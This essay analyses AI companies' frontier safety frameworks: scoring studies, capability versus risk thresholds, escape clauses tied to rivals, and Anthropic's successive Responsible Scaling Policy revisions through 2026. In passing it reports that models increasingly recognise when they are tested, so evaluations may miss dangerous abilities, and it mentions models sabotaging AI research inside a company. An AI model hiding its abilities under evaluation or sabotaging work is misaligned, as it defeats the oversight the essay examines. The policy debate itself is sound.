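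Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. A company with the median score could therefore have tripled it by adopting practices already in use at other companies.

Companies had less to copy when setting thresholds, though. Even a company that borrowed all the best practices would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, compared with 75% on governance. AI companies can adopt the kinds of risk committees and auditors that banks and nuclear plants have had for decades, but Stelling and colleagues suggested that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

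No company stated what probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no acceptable probability. xAI used a lower figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and also gave no acceptable probability. Most capability thresholds relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

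A few thresholds were more specific. OpenAI would place a model at its highest level for self-improvement if the model led to a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. Google DeepMind made its threshold less specific. An earlier version of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, and the next version replaced this with "historical rates".

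The companies did even worse on two things Campos had stressed in 2023. Nine of the twelve scored zero for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and the other three scored 10% or less. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

### What the scores measure

These scores measure what companies write rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little will get a low score, and a careless one can get a high score by promising things it never does. The criteria also reward a framework for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged all this but argued that a low score still matters, because a framework that describes inadequate risk management doesn't give outsiders much to rely on, even if the company follows it.

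SaferAI is also not a neutral judge. The study's criteria come from a risk-management framework that one of its co-authors, Campos, had proposed with others. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third. The study disclosed this and gave its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

Other scoring methods give very different results. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) in Cambridge scored companies' safety policies against a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave Amazon 18% in December 2025. The two assessments covered different documents and used different criteria, so their scores don't contradict each other, but Anthropic's 34% clearly doesn't mean that it does about a third of what it should. The finding that no company states an acceptable probability of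 catastrophe doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in the second full *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They called safety frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but judged their effectiveness "uncertain". They noted that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and found few outside checks on whether companies complied. The report is not fully independent of the December study, because Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote that study and was one of the report's chapter leads.

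### Would numbers be any better?

The main defence of capability thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to use anything else. Koessler and colleagues, who generally favour risk thresholds, called estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". They also worried that a numerical limit would encourage companies to produce low estimates. In the chained example, a company that wanted to pass could lower each guess a little, and no one could prove the guesses wrong. A figure like 1 in 12,000 would look much more scientific than "unlikely" but might be no better informed.

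Campos partly answered this by pointing to nuclear engineers, who in the 1970s also faced rare, extreme events that they poorly understood. They estimated the probabilities anyway, and he thought doing so made the industry more careful. He would also let a company use a scale of probability ranges instead of precise figures. Even a rough scale would separate 1 in 10 from 1 in 1,000. But as Campos himself had emphasised, engineers understand nuclear plants far better than anyone understands language models.

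Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that level, use those as its thresholds, and identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on test results, with the risk estimate as one consideration among several. This would answer Campos's question about "the majority", since the company would have to show how it got from a level of risk to a share of graduates. It would also make it harder for a company to see the result first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

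### Are test results easier to check?

Defenders also say that outsiders can verify a test result more easily than a probability. Two laboratories can give a model the same hundred tasks and compare scores, but they can't use repeated trials to check an estimate of how often terrorists will succeed over the next ten years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that, for any threshold, several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it.

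A well-written capability threshold could meet this standard, but many existing ones don't. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic could keep its ordinary safeguards on a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model was that far away. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that companies also rely on private tests that outsiders can't repeat. It describes the existing thresholds as ad hoc and poorly justified, and proposes a method for translating them into numerical minimums that an auditor could check.

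When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The company could end up unable to show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. This admission supports the critics more than any score does because it came from the company that had used capability thresholds the longest.

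The comparison built into many thresholds also makes them vague. Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they measure this from different starting points. A model that adds a lot compared with an unaided person may add very little compared with a rival's model, so two companies could get identical test results from identical models and reach opposite conclusions.

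### Krueger's objection

Even a precise threshold doesn't help if the tests miss what a model can do. Krueger raised this problem in November 2023 when he objected to Hubinger's claim about reliable testing. His example was chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This can make an existing model more capable without retraining. A company can fine-tune its model and examine its internals, which outsiders usually can't, but Krueger doubted that this was enough when the company was "competing against the entire world's ingenuity". He thought it would take years of research just to find out how far Hubinger's claim was true.

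Hubinger conceded part of the point, but gave three reasons to think the problem was manageable. Such techniques had not improved performance much so far, at least compared with making models larger. A company could also test a model directly for the abilities that would make the techniques work better, such as correcting its own mistakes. And a company that limited its largest model to its own staff and a few partners could test the tools they used with it. He suggested writing into an RSP that once a model got good enough at correcting itself, the company would release it only in settings it could test in advance.

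Later evidence has weakened Hubinger's first reason, that chain-of-thought was "just not that helpful on most tasks". In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that progress increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training. One was to let models use more computing power on intermediate steps before answering, which had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science. They also reported a problem that Krueger had not raised. Models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so tests might miss a dangerous ability.

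Hubinger's proposed rule has held up better as an idea, but following it would be very expensive. Companies now sell models that correct their own work and use all kinds of tools, and no company can inspect every customer's setup in advance. A company that followed the rule would probably have to keep many of its current products off the general market.

Krueger's objection applies to risk thresholds too, because an estimate based on a test that missed something will be too low. But a risk estimate, unlike a simple pass or fail, can account for the chance that the test was wrong. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its tests have missed a dangerous ability, it can include that in its estimate.

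### The provisional first drafts

Defenders had also acknowledged that the early thresholds were incomplete. Hubinger described the first RSPs as commitments "with explicit holes in them". He wanted the policies to state plainly that nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, so that a later version could fill the gap. Admitting a gap is better than making up a standard, and a company that draws attention to the gap isn't safety-washing.

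Campos anticipated the argument that companies would raise their ambitions over time, and asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years. Aviation had taken decades and repeated crashes to improve. Three of those five years have now passed, and the record is mixed. OpenAI added one fairly exact threshold, Google DeepMind removed some of its detail, and Anthropic's policy of May 2025 still did not define the safeguards for ASL-4. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have been an improvement, but it also means that the company was still working out where to set one of its most important thresholds.

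### Has any company adopted a numerical risk threshold?

No company appears to have adopted a numerical risk threshold by December 2026. Stelling and colleagues found none in the twelve frameworks they studied, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described capability thresholds as the usual approach in April 2026. The numbers in frameworks mostly measure something other than risk. For example, Magic, a small AI developer, set thresholds for scores on capability tests, which measure how well a model performs rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

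Nvidia probably came closest. It multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to get a risk score, and sorts models into five levels that require increasingly senior approval. But Stelling and colleagues found that the scores did not seem connected to any particular scenario for how harm might occur. A score of 4 on a company's own scale also can't be compared with a regulator's 1 in 10,000.

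Anthropic has moved part of the way towards assessing risk directly. Since February 2026 it has published Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask outside reviewers to examine them. But in a later version of its policy, Anthropic still begins its industry-wide recommendations with a list of capability thresholds. It presents them as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", which could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The European Union's code of practice now sets requirements for how signatories determine whether a risk is acceptable, which may eventually push them to be more specific.

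## Could a company set its own limits aside?

Even a precise limit won't constrain a company that can waive or rewrite it. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they might loosen their own requirements in response to their rivals' behaviour. All three also expected to keep revising their policies.

The idea of an exception goes back to METR's 2023 proposal. METR worried that RSPs might increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones raced ahead. It suggested making the policies flexible enough that a developer could sometimes continue past its limits if it believed other companies' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk. The developer would first have to exhaust every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation.

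The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would have to admit that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. METR thought a policy with this exception would still be useful, because the company would test its models rigorously and would want its safeguards ready in time to avoid such an admission.

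These conditions are demanding, and few companies would want to tell a government that their product might cause a catastrophe. But METR didn't require the company to tell the public, or explain how anyone would know that the company had exhausted its other options.

### The white knight objection

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos called this the "white knight clause", because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is good and its rivals are bad. He accepted that some companies are safer than others, but he didn't think any company would consider itself bad. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would argue that they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they had to spread the technology widely to keep power from concentrating. Campos concluded that if every company can use the exception, it is "effectively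 killing commitments".

He didn't expect the duty to inform the authorities to help much. The world would need a white knight only if governments had failed to restrain the reckless companies, and those governments probably wouldn't stop the white knight either. He also objected on principle to a company deciding whether to increase the risk of catastrophe for everyone else.

The clause could defeat itself. Suppose companies A and B each promise to stop at the same capability threshold until their safeguards are ready, unless the other company is passing that threshold without safeguards.

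| What each company believes about the other | With the clause | Without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| It will stop | Both stop | Both stop |
| It is going ahead without safeguards | Both go ahead | Both stop |

Both companies can go ahead without either being dishonest, even if the belief that starts it is false. If A wrongly believes that B is going ahead, A will go ahead too, which gives B a real reason to do the same. B's decision will then seem to prove A right, although each company would have stopped if it had been alone. Mistakes like this are easy to make because companies don't tell each other much about the models they are training.

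The case for the clause is stronger if a third company, C, will go ahead whatever the others do. Without the clause, A and B stop and C takes the lead, which is what METR feared. With the clause, all three go ahead, which is better only if A and B can use their models to reduce the danger from C's by more than the danger they add. Campos argues that A and B will always think they can.

The standard of proof also matters. If suspicion is enough to invoke the clause, either A or B can pass the threshold because it wrongly suspects the other has, and the other can then follow. If each must first confirm that the other has passed the threshold, neither can use the clause to pass it first, though both could still invoke the clause if C passed the threshold.

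### What the companies wrote

Anthropic included an exception in its first policy and replaced it with a broader one in October 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause on rivals under the heading "Marginal risk". The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* made Google DeepMind's commitments depend on other companies, and the September 2025 version changed the wording.

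| Version | What a rival has to do | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, in a situation where AI would help with defence | Consult government authorities, and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in urging the US government to act |
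| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, add no meaningful risk overall, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified alongside this wording |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Offer a similarly capable model with few safeguards | Nothing specified alongside this wording |

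Anthropic's first exception was for an "extreme emergency", and its example of a "clearly bad actor" was a rogue state. IAPS called this exception narrow, and even Campos was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of METR's idea. The 2024 exception covered any frontier developer, which could include an ordinary commercial competitor. Anthropic also dropped its promise to consult the authorities before loosening its safeguards.

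Anthropic's reasoning also changed. In 2023, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". In 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". A rival's release could now reduce the safeguards that a threshold required. It still could not move a model back below the threshold, because Anthropic continued to measure its models' capabilities against what people could do with the resources of 2023.

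The trouble with this reasoning is that small increases in risk add up. If five companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe, each can truthfully say that it added only one point, but together they have added five. GovAI also noted that a company that wants to use such a clause has an incentive to argue that its own contribution is small even when it isn't.

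Anthropic also made the broader exception less conspicuous. The 2023 version was in the main text, but the 2024 version was in a footnote, and the company did not mention the change in its list of the most notable revisions. Anthropic opened the document by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. GovAI concluded that the exception had made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. Someone who read only the opening would have thought the commitments were firmer, which supports the charge of safety-washing.

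OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions of the five, but it still drew criticism. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and then lists the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had focused on this line.

The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival prevents the two from undercutting each other indefinitely. But the condition is weak if the rival has hardly any safeguards, because OpenAI would need only slightly more. The main protection would then be OpenAI's own judgement that it was not meaningfully increasing the overall risk. A group of its senior staff advises on safeguards, its leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

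OpenAI also takes rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the staff group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it looks at several factors, including the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI does not require a public announcement for this part of the assessment.

Google DeepMind's February wording was the loosest. The company warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other companies adopted similar ones, which could have excused it from almost anything in the document. It removed that sentence in September, but made rivals part of its ordinary test of whether a risk is acceptable. It reasoned that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk from its own release "is likely low". It could also accept its security as adequate if it matched that of comparable models. Under that rule, a company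 has no reason to improve if its rivals are all equally lax.

### The power to amend

A company that can change its policy doesn't need an exception to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish the new version before it takes effect and keep a log of what changed, but it set no minimum notice period, so it could publish a change one day and rely on it the next.

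The 2023 policy even included a procedure for revising a test that a model had just triggered. Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If it found that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level of danger, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. There was a good reason for this, since Anthropic had designed the tests to trigger early. But it meant that the company could reconsider a test after seeing the result.

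In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote much of the policy. SaferAI considered the new version a retreat.

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests specified in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Longest gap between full assessments | Three months | Six months of accumulated improvements | The shorter gap left too little time to improve the tests |
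| Safety margin | A sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power and better methods | No fixed figure | The science is not mature enough to set one |
| Ability to replicate autonomously | 50% success on a list of tasks triggers ASL-3 | A checkpoint that leads to more testing and preparation | These abilities, at the level first chosen, do not need ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Detailed measures | Outcomes that the safeguards must achieve | Safeguards can adapt as knowledge improves |

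Each reason is plausible, but most of these changes gave the company more discretion. Anthropic did tighten other parts of the policy. It added a threshold for models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it now had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

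The new version also gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold. They had to inform the board and the Trust before releasing it, but didn't need their approval. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models, because holding one back might endanger the company. Another replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified the tests either, and that the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. The point about the tests is fair, but whoever approves the report still decides whether the model is far enough below the threshold.

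Anthropic amended the policy twice more in 2025. In March, according to its changelog, it dropped its promise to define the next level of dangerous capability before building models at the current one. It said that capabilities don't fall naturally into levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, which partly fulfilled the original promise. But defenders of the policy had cited that promise when critics complained that ASL-4 was undefined.

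The May amendment was narrower but looks worse. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. On 14 May, days before it released its Claude 4 models, Anthropic extended this exclusion to all insiders compromised by a state and to sophisticated insiders generally.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of danger. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

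The argument about weapons is weaker than it sounds, because even if only a few employees could steal a model, one of them could leak it to everyone. Anthropic could reply that such a leak is very unlikely, but it did not publish an estimate. No public evidence shows that the company would have failed the older standard, or that it changed it in order to pass. Still, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company relaxes a requirement just before a major release.

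### Would the conditions ever force a pause?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic's first policy would make it pause even if the company followed it exactly. The security conditions for ASL-3 were a checklist of measures that Anthropic already planned to take and could take whenever it wanted. They would be expensive, but he could not imagine the company wanting to keep scaling and being unable to complete the list. He compared this to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research, which nobody would call a commitment to pause.

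A defender of the policy replied that Anthropic had to have the security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, so it would have to stop if the security work ran late. The defender conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause, and that much depended on how Anthropic eventually defined ASL-4. At one point, a prediction market put the chance that the security conditions would cause a pause of at least a month at 35%, which led another critic to take the commitment somewhat more seriously.

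Others replied that a conditional pause is supposed to end when its conditions are met. A company that prepares early enough never has to pause, which gives it a reason to prepare early. This is right, so a company's never pausing doesn't show that its policy failed. But it doesn't address Habryka's complaint about what people called the policy. If the conditions are easy to meet, "we will pause unless we meet them" is true, but it sounds like a much bigger promise than "we will improve our security".

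Habryka's argument works best for security. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic also needed leading experts to try hard to get help from it that would be useful for causing a catastrophe, and to fail. No company can guarantee that result by completing a list. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that higher levels might require scientific breakthroughs. The critics wanted more conditions of this sort, such as solving a particular open problem in alignment, with an agreed way to verify the solution.

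The 2024 rewrite partly did this by replacing lists of required measures with required outcomes. A company can try to achieve an outcome and fail, so in principle an outcome requirement is more likely to cause a pause. But outsiders can check a list of measures more easily than whether a company is "highly protected" against thieves. Anthropic left that judgement to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

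OpenAI's strictest rule raises a similar problem. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not written that standard, so the length of any halt would depend partly on how demanding OpenAI decided to make it.

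## What did Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment show?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with a complete rewrite and dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

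Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, the same one that led METR to suggest an escape clause in 2023. Anthropic added that a careful company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

| Threshold | What Anthropic promises on its own | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
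| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model significantly helps expert teams make new weapons of this type | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND Security Level 4 |
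| People rely on AI systems so heavily that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI dramatically accelerates research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and publish findings for outside review | A strong argument that no user, thief or insider, up to the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

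Security Level 4, as defined by the research organisation RAND, would protect a model's weights from theft by states. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised roughly this protection as its next level of security. The change affects the safeguards Anthropic had promised for more dangerous models. GovAI pointed out that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in force. It still screens for dangerous requests with classifiers (separate AI systems trained to catch them), and still pays outsiders to find ways around them. In the last row of the table, Anthropic promises to do research and report on it, but recommends that developers show their models are safe.

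Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for this. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company grades its own progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

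These documents have some substance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its paid outsiders combined. Anthropic reported meeting it in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its own argument could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than the company believes. But it rates dangers as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", the kind of wording Campos complained about in 2023.

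### When would Anthropic still have to stop?

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. The first three rows of the table below come from Anthropic, and the fourth shows what they leave out. "Highly capable" refers to the automated research threshold in the last row of the table above.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
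| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind with weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell how good they are | Nothing that would require a delay |

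The fourth situation is probably the most common. Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to know which scenario applied. Its chief executive describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI and puts the leading American companies only a few months apart (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

GovAI described the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches give similar results when companies know what their rivals are doing, but when they don't know, only the old policy required a pause.

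### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it since February 2025. He thought the old policy had design flaws. In a personal defence of the change, he denied that Anthropic was responding to a sudden rise in danger or to new disappointment with politicians.

His first objection was to pausing alone. He argued that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so it would not lead to a general slowdown. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause by itself, but he couldn't specify them in advance confidently enough to promise it. They would depend on the politics of the time and on who would find the evidence convincing.

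Karnofsky also thought the next set of targets was out of reach. People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would need protection against state-backed thieves once its models passed certain thresholds, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance that the models would pass them within two years. He saw no plausible way to get such security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He cited RAND's judgement that its highest level, Security Level 5, is not currently possible. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because Anthropic's own recommendation is roughly Level 4.

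In his experience, an impossible target did not make people work harder. The ASL-3 target had been difficult but achievable, and it had got many teams to cooperate. With ASL-4, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope not to need the higher standard soon. He compared this to running, where he goes faster trying for a personal record than a world record.

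The most worrying part of his account is that he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the abilities being tested for and that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would do the company great harm and, in his view, bring the public little benefit. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make an unreasonable decision.

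Critics of RSPs had long suspected that companies would feel this pressure, and Karnofsky was in a position to know. But the pressure also shows that the commitment had some force, because people inside the company behaved as though a finding of danger would have real consequences for them. Removing those consequences makes it easier to reach an honest finding, but also makes the finding matter less.

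### The grey zone

Karnofsky's other argument was that there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. He had come to this view since the 2023 proposals, which assumed that a model would cross a fairly clear line and that a company could then stop and alert the world.

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its latest model added little risk of biological or chemical attack. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

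Suppose the evidence fits any yearly risk of catastrophe between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. A company that tolerates 1 in 10,000 can't show that it is within its limit. It also can't convince a sceptical government that the risk is above 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky expected that if such a company paused, most people would think it was crying wolf, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

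The grey zone is a serious problem if a pause is meant to work as an alarm, but less so if it is meant to stop the company from adding to the risk. Under the safety-engineering standard that Campos applied in 2023, the whole grey zone is unsafe. Karnofsky accepted that he had overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI that way. His argument explains why a lone pause might achieve little politically, but not why the public should bear the risk while the evidence remains unclear.

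Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used its escape clause when needed. Karnofsky thought this would have been defensible, but he expected that announcing the clause's use would cause no useful alarm and would teach other companies that they could abandon a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly and early. He also thought staff could not work towards both the Roadmap's achievable goals and the old policy's far more demanding ones.

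### Had it ever been a firm promise?

Karnofsky said that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had told people so. He had expected the first version to change a lot, as other new projects he had worked on had. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

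Oliver Habryka, who had doubted in 2023 that the policy would ever cause a pause, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which he complained to Anthropic employees that the company had broken what he took to be a promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. They answered that the RSP was the company's real commitment and that he should hold it to that. He said none of them told him that the RSP applied only if other companies adopted something similar. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments to him had been consistent.

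Outsiders can't check these private conversations, but public evidence supports the same conclusion. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the footnote that had let it lower its safeguards in response to a rival. Even Anthropic seems to have overlooked this exception when summarising its old policy.

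Karnofsky's earlier writing supports both sides. In an essay on if-then commitments, he described companies delaying development "if needed" until their safeguards were ready, and one reader found it odd to interpret this as "unless others don't delay". But in the same essay, Karnofsky recommended an escape clause in case a less careful developer was close to building more capable models.

Evan Hubinger defended the narrower claim that the old text had made the conditions for a pause very clear. He said that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a different question. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition at any time. He argued that a pause depended in practice on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

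Habryka is right about enforcement, since nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped the change. But a promise that a company can break still has some value if breaking it is embarrassing, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests this promise had some. Another commenter said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

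### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months, as the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefined the automated research threshold, changed how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and stated that it may pause even when none of its promises to delay applies |
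| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for it |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and refined the rules for analysing individual models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the automated research threshold, reduced the number of staff who must receive completely unredacted Risk Reports, and required the company to disclose each redaction to the public |

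The changes in version 3.2 gave people outside management more power, but those in version 3.4 were mixed. Anthropic had promised to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and changed this to at least 200 employees. It said that some information was too sensitive to share that widely in a company growing so quickly. Everyone with regular clearance would still get a lightly redacted copy.

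The pause wording added in version 3.1 answers some of the criticism, but Anthropic described it as a clarification. By version 3.4, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases its promises did not cover, which does not commit it to pausing.

Anthropic's May revision made the weapons threshold more specific. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. After the revision, the model had to be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapons only had to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. The revision raised the ability required and lowered the harm required, so its overall effect is unclear.

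The automated research threshold changed the most. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It was also met if the company observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, automation was plausibly a major cause, and further acceleration was likely to follow.

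Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. To double that rate, a company would have to achieve roughly an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year.

Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if other obstacles had cut progress to half its old speed and AI tools then doubled it, bringing it back to normal. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress in this case would be no faster than before the obstacles. That is a reasonable aim, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

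### Did the promise go just before it mattered?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met this threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

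The version 3.0 threshold took its working definition from the highest AI research threshold in the old policy. According to Karnofsky, declaring that a model had passed the old threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. Less than nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the newer threshold.

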